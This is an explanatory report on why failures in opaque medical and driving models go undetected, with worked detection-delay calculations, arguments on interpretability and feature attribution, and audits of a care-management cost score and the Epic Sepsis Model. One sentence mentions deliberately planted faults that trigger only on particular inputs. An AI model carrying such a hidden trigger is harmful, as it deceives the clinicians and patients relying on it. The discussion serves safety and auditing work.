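# How opaque models affect the detection of failures in deployed medical and driving systems

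## Opaque models, and the steps from a failure to its diagnosis

Machine-learning models are computer programs that get their rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Hospitals use them to flag patients who may be about to deteriorate and to sort X-rays, and carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians, signs and other traffic. Some of these models have made the same kind of mistake for months or years before anyone noticed, and in some cases nobody could say why even then. Companies keep models secret, hospitals lose track of what happened to patients, and some models go into use with very little testing. Any of these could cause such a delay even if people could see how the model reaches its outputs, although the usual explanation is that they can't, because the models are "black boxes".

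### Why learned models fail quietly

A programmer who writes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might enter a rule such as "alert if temperature is above 38.3 and heart rate is above 90". Anyone who can open the program can read that rule and disagree with it. The developer of a learned model instead collects thousands of past admissions, marks which patients had sepsis, picks a general form of model and runs a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs match the marks as closely as possible. Developers choose the architecture, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the final values of the weights (Zednik, 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*). This hardly matters in a small model, because one can read the weights afterwards. In a large neural network the weights interact in nonlinear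 ways, and an engineer who knows them all may still not know why a particular X-ray got a particular score.

Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message. A learned model turns whatever numbers it receives into a score, and a wrong score looks just like a right one. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, call this failing "silently". When Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners for their top five problems with models in use, 19 picked silent failure, more than picked any other problem. Asked how they find out that a model isn't working properly, 19 named user feedback, 16 named monitoring tools and 7 named system crashes. The exact counts don't mean much, because the survey used a small convenience sample and six of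 the 30 had no experience of models in production, but the answers fit an e-commerce practitioner's remark to Leest and colleagues that "our colleagues are our monitoring tool".

### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

A model is opaque to a person who cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its output. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that a system is opaque only relative to somebody who lacks the knowledge that would explain its behaviour.

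Suppose a company sells hospitals a sepsis score that adds up points for eight measurements. The doctors see a number from 0 to 100 beside each patient's name, but the company won't tell them which measurements it uses or how many points each one carries. When the scores on the kidney ward start to climb, the doctors can't tell whether their patients are sicker or the score is wrong. The company's engineer opens a file, sees that a blood marker of kidney function carries a third of the points, and makes a good guess at the cause within a minute. The model is opaque to the hospital because the company withholds these details. If the company replaced the sum with a neural network of ten million weights, the engineer would have about as much trouble finding the cause as the doctors.

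The eight-item score is opaque to the hospital because of secrecy. People could understand the model, but its owner withholds the variables, the weights or the test results. The Epic Sepsis Model is a real example of a simple model that its maker kept secret. The network is opaque to the engineer because of complexity. Everything about the model is available, but people still can't follow the computation. A hospital that buys a secret neural network faces both kinds of opacity.

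Most distinctions between kinds of opacity go back to a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) lists her three forms as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and a "cognitive mismatch" between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and human-scale reasoning. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post about Burrell's paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, proposes a different remedy for each. Legislators can undo secrecy laws or appoint auditors against concealment, schools can teach people to read code, and little can be done about the mismatch except building the system differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a classification of problems in AI governance, also distinguishes proprietary opacity from complexity.

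Burrell's scheme needs two changes to explain why faults go unnoticed. The first is to drop technical illiteracy as a separate category, because a hospital whose doctors can't read code can hire someone who can, and asking to whom the model is opaque already covers it. The second is to add missing records, which are not a kind of opacity, because even a perfectly legible model can go wrong for years if nobody learns which of its patients fell ill. Missing records include every case in which nobody kept, linked or shared the inputs, outputs or outcomes that a check would need.

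According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, the true answers are often unavailable while a model is running, so operators watch for shifts in its inputs and outputs instead. Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence needed to check it. Leest and colleagues describe this problem for patients at risk of readmission. If staff step in early and the patient is not readmitted, nobody can say whether the prediction was right. Some of the teams they interviewed deliberately took no action on a small share of cases to provide a comparison, but this is hard to propose on a hospital ward. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises the related concern that once radiologists stop reading the X-rays a program has passed as normal, the hospital has no second readings to check the program against.

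### From first use to repair

The timeline of a failure has up to five events: people put the system into use, see a first sign of trouble, establish that the system is failing (detection), establish the cause well enough to repair the system (diagnosis), and repair it. Opacity can lengthen each of the four intervals between these events, for a different reason in each case.

A person who can read the model might spot an absurd weight before any bad results appear, or at least know which patients to monitor. If nobody can read it, the first sign of a failure has to come from bad results.

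An odd output can be the first sign of a failure, but it isn't enough to detect one, because the output may be correct. A doctor who disagrees with a score and can't see its basis doesn't know whether the score reflects something she missed. If the vendor also withholds its test results, the hospital has nothing to compare its own experience with. Counting outcomes usually settles the question, and for that the hospital needs records more than access to the model's weights.

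Complexity seems to do the most harm between detection and diagnosis, but the cause of a failure may lie outside the model. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, and in six of the seven the dominant kind of failure was damaged or missing data. One team spent two busy weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the intake of source data. Another noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Reading the model's weights would probably have helped neither team, and most of the groups lacked a map of how data flowed through their systems. No hospital or carmaker took part, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to them, but hospital records pass through many similar data-processing steps.

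The next step after diagnosis is to choose a repair. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause before deciding whether to retrain the model on new data, recalibrate its outputs or change its structure. If the model is too complex to follow, engineers will struggle to confirm that the fault has gone and not just moved. If the model is secret, the hospital has to wait for the vendor. The steps don't always come in this order. A hospital can switch off a failing model without knowing what is wrong with it, and 21 of the 30 practitioners whom Abdelkader and colleagues surveyed named retraining as a proper response when a model starts to go wrong. Retraining may well cure a fault that nobody has understood, but it may also hide the fault.

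### What goes wrong

Shortcuts and proxy labels are two common kinds of fault. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites tests of models for finding Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of the models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A proxy label is a quantity that the model learns to predict in place of the one that matters. If developers use the cost of care to stand for illness, the model will underestimate how ill people are when they get little care.

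Label leakage means that the inputs already reveal the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics that doctors have already started for sepsis. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of predicting death in hospital from a code for brain death, which staff finalise only after the stay ends. Such a model performs very well on old records but is of little use at the bedside. Changed conditions are differences between the setting that produced the training data and the setting where the model now runs. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* mentions laboratory values that shift when a hospital buys new instruments. A good average can hide poor accuracy in a subgroup. If a model catches 85% of cases in most patients but only 40% in a group that makes up a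 twentieth of the cases, the overall figure is still about 83%.

Being able to read the model would help more with some of the five than with others. A reader might find a shortcut or a leaking input in the list of variables. To find a proxy label, one has to ask what the developers trained the model to predict, because the label is not in the weights. Inspecting the model would not reveal a change in the hospital's laboratory equipment either.

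### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 invented hospital stays, 200 of them with sepsis, and a model that raises an alarm whenever its score passes some threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No sepsis | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, here 160 of 1,140, or 14%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model gives only "alarm" or "no alarm", the patient with sepsis ranks higher in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs and the two tie in another 26%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.85.

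A model with a fairly good AUROC can be wrong in six out of seven alarms just because sepsis is rare in this hospital. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* warns of this problem in a cohort where the event occurred in only 0.31% of people. At that rate, a model that caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would be right in about one alarm in 41.

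The measures also need different records. A hospital can work out the positive predictive value by following up the 1,140 patients with alarms, but to work out sensitivity it has to find the 40 patients the model missed among the 8,860 whom nobody had a reason to look at. The figures also go out of date. External validation, or testing a model on patients or places that played no part in building it, is a stronger check than testing on more of the same data, but *Validation is not enough* objects to treating any single test as proof that a model will stay reliable in use.

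### Readable models, explanations and two kinds of driving system

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its rules or weights directly. Grote gives decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) as standard examples. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method, which leaves the model unchanged. The best-known kind is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

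An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and critics doubt that post hoc explanations do. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. They accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue that approximations can still be useful, for instance in helping a doctor predict how changing the inputs would change the output. That seems fair for a doctor deciding how much weight to give a score, but it is less reassuring for an engineer, who may repair the wrong thing if the heat map is misleading.

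In driving, the corresponding choice is between modular and end-to-end architectures. A modular driving system has separate components for perception, prediction and planning. The perception component might output "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, moving left", and a recorder can store that message. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a modular system. An end-to-end driving model is one network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. It may contain nothing that corresponds to "pedestrian", in which case there is no such message to store unless the builders also train the network to produce one. Each component of a modular system can also be an opaque network, in which case people can read only the messages between components, and only if those messages were recorded.

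### The question to test

The question is whether the failure would have been found or explained sooner if the model had been legible and everything else had been equal, including the testing, the records and the overworked staff. Grote argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new patients. This sounds right, but a model can work badly and still have failures that are quick to diagnose.

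Nobody can compare an opaque model with a readable one in a real case, because no second hospital used a readable version of the same model on the same patients. Theoretical work can establish what a reader could learn from a model, but not whether anyone would have read it. Auditors of hospital scores can measure how badly a model performed, but if the vendor denied them access to it, they can't say how much time access would have saved. Laboratory researchers do have access, so secrecy doesn't hinder them, but they are looking for faults and ward staff are not. Crash investigators examine causes in depth, but crashes are obvious, so their work is much more relevant to diagnosis than to detection. Public registers cover many more incidents in much less detail.

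Experiments come closest to holding everything else equal. Researchers who plant a fault know the correct diagnosis and can vary how much of the model people see, but they choose the faults, which may be cruder than natural ones. Experiments on users show whether people catch errors during a short task, but those conditions are very different from a night shift in the third year of using the same alarm. Trials of audit and recording tools can show that a tool finds faults when someone uses it, but not whether hospitals and carmakers will use it.

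## Theoretical arguments on what reading a model adds to watching its results

Reading a model can speed up the detection of failures only if counting its errors is slow, so the first question is how long the counting takes.

### How long detection takes from results alone

Suppose a model's error rate is normally p0 = 0.05 and rises to p1 = 0.10 after some change. The observed rate also varies by chance from week to week, so the hospital needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A common one is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a running score that rises with every error and falls with every correct output, but never drops below zero. Each error adds ln(p1/p0), or about 0.69, and each correct output adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), or about −0.054. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

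While the model works normally, the score drifts downwards and keeps returning to zero. Once the error rate is p1, the score climbs, and its average gain per checked case is

KL(p1, p0) = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell data with error rate p1 from data with error rate p0. The number of checked cases between the change and the alarm is therefore roughly

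delay ≈ h / KL(p1, p0).

A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. On average, at least e^h checked cases pass between false alarms, so h = ln 1000, or about 6.9, allows an average of at most one false alarm per thousand checked cases. In the example, KL is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.021, and the delay is about 335 checked cases. By then the hospital has seen about 33 errors instead of the expected 17.

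A hospital that scores 50 patients a day takes about a week to score 335. Detecting a fault takes much longer if it affects only a small group of patients, or if staff rarely find out whether the model was right.

| Who is affected and what the hospital checks | Patients before the alarm | Time at 50 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| All patients affected, every outcome checked | 335 | 1 week |
| 5% of patients affected, that group monitored separately | 6,700 | 4 months |
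| The same, with one outcome in ten checked | 67,000 | almost 4 years |
| 5% of patients affected, only the overall error rate monitored, every outcome checked | 107,000 | almost 6 years |

The last row is so bad because doubling the errors in a twentieth of the patients only raises the overall rate from 5% to 5.25%. The obvious remedy is to monitor many groups at once. To watch a hundred groups without getting more false alarms in total, the hospital has to add ln 100 to h, which lengthens the delay in each group by only two thirds. But this works only if someone records the variable that defines the group. Hospitals record age and sex, but nobody sorts patients by a tag in the corner of their X-rays unless they already suspect the tag is a problem.

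The calculation also assumes that p0 is known. If the model was faulty from its first day, the hospital will see no change, and without the vendor's test results it may mistake the faulty rate for the normal one.

When outcomes arrive late, that delay adds to every row of the table, and some outcomes never contradict the model. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly deems treatment futile. The patient gets no treatment and dies, and the death counts as a correct prediction. Counting more outcomes would not reveal this fault. The paper also lists, as a possible source of error, deliberately planted faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and finding one of these by counting would take luck.

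In driving, the failures that matter most are so rare that a test may not contain any. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a test needs enough miles without a fatal crash to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 2.996, so n is about 3/p, a result known as the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got about 275 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Ruling out a single fault that causes a tenth as many deaths would take about ten times the distance,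 and a big software update arguably means starting the count again. Companies can learn faster from near misses and hard braking, which are far more common, provided these predict fatal crashes.

Being able to read a model helps most where failures are rare, the affected group is small, or outcomes are late, missing or distorted by the model's own use. A chest physician who sees that a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk can object on the first day, even though outcomes may keep matching the rule for as long as asthmatics get extra care. For a common failure with quick outcomes, reading the model speeds up detection by perhaps a week and mostly helps to find the cause.

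### Readable models or better trials

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, and suggests banning an opaque model for certain decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. Rudin calls the standard objection that interpretable models are less accurate a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. Finite data usually allow many models that predict about equally well, known as the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist, not as a guarantee that anyone can find them.

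Her main example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model using age, sex and previous offences is about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A three-entry form is also short enough for a defendant to check.

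Rudin's stronger point about finding faults is that a separate explanation of an opaque model can lead to a wrong diagnosis, so people who use both "must troubleshoot two models rather than one". Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, saw that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, an engineer who trusted the approximation would have looked for a race variable that wasn't there. Any disparity in the scores would be just as real but would need a different repair.

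She also draws on her work on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions. This is decent evidence about developers improving their own model, but a ward using a finished model is in a different situation. Another of her examples is weaker, because researchers did notice that a neural network was relying on the word "portable" in chest X-rays. She asserts that this reliance would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with explanations.

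The philosopher Alex John London (2019) would put the effort into clinical trials rather than into reading models. As Grote reconstructs the argument, medicine has long accepted treatments that nobody can explain, because trials showed that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. Learned models exploit associations, not causes, so a causal explanation of a model's output is often misleading. This objection applies to reading a model as well as to heat maps. A doctor may accept a bad model because its weights look sensible, or reject a good one because a weight looks odd, and a trial would be a better guide in both cases. On this view, requiring an understanding of models but not of drugs is a double standard that leads to deaths whenever the readable model is the less accurate one.

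That argument seems right about whether to adopt a model, but much less so about detecting later failures. Grote objects that drug trial results often carry over to other hospitals, whereas a model's performance can collapse at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left many of the images ungradable. Failures that affect small groups are also hard to detect in trials. If 1,000 trial patients get the model's advice and 50 of them belong to the affected group, an increase in that group's error rate from 5% to 10% produces only two or three extra errors, too few to notice.

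Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also favour validation but make a narrower case. They argue that current methods of explaining opaque models are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when doctors make decisions about individual patients. Rudin shares their low opinion of post hoc explanations and would agree with nearly all of this, but she wants to replace the opaque model, while they want to test it more thoroughly. Their argument does not settle whether an engineer could find a shortcut the model had learned by looking at thousands of explanations at once.

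Hatherley and co-authors go further than Rudin, arguing that a readable model can serve patients better even if it is less accurate. How much a model helps patients depends on what doctors do with its output, and people often reject an algorithm that they find opaque or have seen make a mistake. In an invented example, an opaque model catches 85 of 100 cases and doctors act on 60% of its correct alarms, while a readable model catches 80 and doctors act on 70%. The readable model then helps 56 patients and the opaque one 51. The opaque model would help more patients if doctors followed both equally often. A doctor who can follow a model's reasoning may also be slower to suspect that it is wrong, which could reduce the readable model's benefit.

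### Equal on the test set, different in use

Underspecification is a problem for both camps. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the developers set aside for testing. For example, every very sick patient in the training hospital might have both a high lactate level and an X-ray from a portable machine. One model may rely on lactate, another on the machine and a third on a bit of each. All three get identical results on the held-out data, but their results differ once the hospital starts using the portable machine for everyone.

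Underspecification differs from the familiar case in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the doctors' judgement, so any procedure that rewards accuracy would favour a model that used them. Two identically trained models should then have the same defect, whereas with underspecification their defects may differ because of something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for images, medical scans, language and health records, changing only choices that left the held-out results the same, and found differences on further tests in every application.

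An engineer who has traced a fault in one version of a model can't assume that the next version has the same fault, and retraining may just replace it with another. Good results on held-out data can't show which fault, if any, the new version has. This weakens any version of London's position that relies on a single validation.

But the remedy that D'Amour and colleagues propose is more testing, which doesn't require reading the model. They use several types of "stress test". A stratified test compares performance between subgroups. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as the camera used. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. An engineer who suspected that a model relied on the portable machine could edit the tag out of an X-ray and run the model again. Reading the model can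 supply that suspicion. With three readable models, the weights would show which of them used the machine, whereas with a neural network someone has to think of the machine before testing for it.

Rudin's Rashomon argument that a good simple model exists relies on underspecification, the same abundance of equally good models that makes testing unreliable. But simple models can be underspecified too, and D'Amour and colleagues include some among their examples, so a readable model still has to pass the stress tests.

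### What feature attributions can reveal

If people can't read a model, a post hoc explanation might still lead them to suspect a failure. For tabular data, the most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a popular method, averages the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline case to the patient's case.

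*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that feature attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough for its output to vary freely between one input and another, as a neural network's can. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and a baseline output, such as the average over all patients. It is linear if, whenever one model is a weighted sum of two others, the first model's attributions are the same weighted sum of the other two models' attributions.

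An invented example shows the idea behind the proof. A risk score depends only on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The baseline risk is 10% and the patient's is 30%, so a complete method that gives nothing to irrelevant inputs must attribute 20 percentage points to creatinine. In model A the risk keeps rising as creatinine rises further, while in model B it peaks at this patient's level and then falls, so sicker patients get lower risk scores. Only B has this dangerous fault, but the attribution is 20 points in both models. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attributions whether a small rise in creatinine would raise or lower the risk. The theorem is that the rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding spurious features, which is what someone looking for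 shortcuts needs to do.

They also offer a solution, which is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. Two extra queries with slightly higher creatinine would expose model B. This requires access to the model but no understanding of its weights, so the model's complexity is no longer an obstacle. Secrecy still is, unless the vendor lets outsiders run the model on inputs of their choice.

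The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models may not vary as sharply as the proof allows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It considers all the models that fit the user's background knowledge and the output for one patient, and examines whether an explanation narrows down how those models could behave on other patients. If the models can be arbitrarily complex, neither one explanation nor any finite number of them does so. This holds for SHAP on decision trees of any depth and for gradients on differentiable functions in general. The same explanations become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow, or that the function's slopes are small and change gradually. Explanations therefore work best on models that are already fairly simple, which limits their use as a substitute for simplicity.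 The paper acknowledges that this may not be a big problem for debugging, where a hint that is sometimes wrong can still be worth following up.

Other replies dispute the theorem's assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. Its theorems show that attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that giving the whole group a single score can work. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity. They define attributions for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build up more complex models from those. But avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't by itself solve the problem. One of their constructions holds an input at the patient's value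 and averages the output over all the other inputs. For the creatinine score this gives 30% in both models, so the user still can't tell A from B without trying other values.

Some of the negative results apply to readable models as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete now means that the ranking leaves no pair undecided. If a hospital retrains its model and gets an equally good one that reverses the order of lactate and the portable machine, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the two models. The weights of a logistic regression could switch places in the same way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that popular attribution methods give importance to suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical link to the illness but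 help the model cancel out noise in another input. For a linear model, some of these methods return the weights themselves, so a person reading the weights directly would be misled in the same way. For an engineer this isn't really an error, because the model does use the variable, but a doctor who took the variable for a sign of disease would be mistaken.

### Predictions that evidence can test

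If Rudin is right, outsiders who gain access to a failing hospital score will often find the cause in its list of variables. On London's view, comparing scores with outcomes would have revealed the failure without anyone reading the model, and sooner. Audits of scores in use can test both claims if they record when outsiders could first see the model and when they could first compare its scores with outcomes. Audits can also show how often the cause was something that can't be seen in the weights, such as the choice of what to predict.

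If a neural network's complexity is itself a serious obstacle, researchers with full access to the network should struggle to explain its failures. If they can usually explain them by editing inputs and comparing outputs, long delays are more likely due to secrecy and missing records. Laboratory tests of image models provide direct evidence on this question. Crash investigations provide similar evidence for driving, where modular systems should be quicker to diagnose than end-to-end models if complexity is the obstacle.

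The theorems on attribution show that it can fail, but they don't predict how often it does in models that people actually train. Experiments with planted faults can measure this. They should compare attribution with direct queries of the model, because doing better than chance is a weak test. Hatherley's argument depends on doctors using readable models more wisely than opaque ones and catching more of the models' errors. Experiments with users can test this, at least over a short task.

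## Independent audits of hospital risk scores already in use

An audit of a hospital risk score compares its past scores with what then happened to the patients. Outsiders have studied three scores closely enough to date most of the steps from first use to repair. One selects chronically ill Americans for extra care, another warns American hospital staff of sepsis, and the third ranks patients in the United Kingdom for donated livers. The two American scores are proprietary, while the liver score uses a published formula. The liver score has had two faults with separate histories, so it has two columns in the table.

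| | Care-management score | Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Liver score, cancer patients | Liver score, younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 2015 or earlier | 2018 | March 2018 | March 2018 |
| First sign of trouble | Not known | Not known | Few livers for cancer patients, from 2018 | A patient group's warning, 2015 |
| Failure established | 2019 | June 2021 | By October 2022 | 2023–2024 |
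| Cause established | 2019 | Suspected in 2021, measured in 2024 | By 2023 | 2015 |
| Repair | Planned in 2019 | New version in 2022, but many hospitals kept the old one | October 2022 | None by October 2025 |

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy a score to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such score at a large academic hospital. The score used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

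The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and costs. If the score measured the need for care, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more kidney failure.

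The cause was that the developers had trained the model to predict a proxy label, the next year's medical costs. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they have more trouble getting care, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this.

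To see how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared the White patients just above the 97th percentile with the Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5% of those the hospital would automatically put forward, up from 17.7%.

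No model could fully match the simulated result, because the simulation used illnesses that a model would have to predict. The researchers also trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Doctors' judgement had made little difference to the share of Black patients who entered the programme, which was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

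When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were planning to put an improved label into a future release.

The model's complexity did not contribute to this delay, because the researchers could do the audit without the weights. They needed only the inputs, the scores, the outcomes and the quantity the model was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues blame secrecy for the lack of similar studies, because outsiders without this information can only guess why a score treats two groups differently. They describe their own access as rare, but they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, so a customer could evidently get everything the audit required.

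The cost label was also fairly well known. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. That comparison could not have revealed the fault, because it used the same proxy to evaluate them. The main obstacle, then, was that nobody had linked the scores to patients' health and compared the results by race. In this report's terms, that is a case of missing records, although the hospital already had the records and only needed to link them.

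Secrecy probably did more harm after the discovery than before it. The paper did not name the product or its maker, so hospital staff who read about the study could not tell from it whether their own risk score was the faulty one. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight top health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment.

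### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. It released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Version 1 gave scores from 0 to 100. It was a penalized logistic regression, a readable kind of model in which a penalty during training keeps the weights small.

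In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an audit of Epic's sepsis prediction model covering nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, by the university's health policy institute (IHPI). The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Andrew Wong, the lead author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

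Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the auditors, conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and said the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh objected that Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. This is a proxy label too, and it made both the model and its advertised accuracy less useful to a doctor who wants a warning.

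The time needed to count errors explains little of the three years between release and detection. The Michigan hospital was recording scores by October 2018, and a later audit of its data includes about 2,900 stays a month, 140 of them with sepsis. By a standard approximation, one month of those records is enough to measure an AUROC of 0.63 to within about 0.05 in either direction, which would have ruled out 0.76. The hospital could have known this before the end of 2018, without access to Epic's weights, if it had decided to check.

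The later audit, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), examined whether the scores rose before clinicians suspected sepsis or only afterwards. For 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, it recorded when each patient first met the formal criteria for sepsis and when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Any of these orders suggests that somebody already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

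The researchers then gave each hospital stay the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off time, and repeated this with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

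The first row looks impressive because it includes scores from after the diagnosis, when the patient's record contains many signs of treatment. The second row leaves out those scores but keeps the ones from the hours between clinicians starting to act and the patient meeting the criteria. In the third row, which covers the period when a warning would be most useful, the model does no better than guessing.

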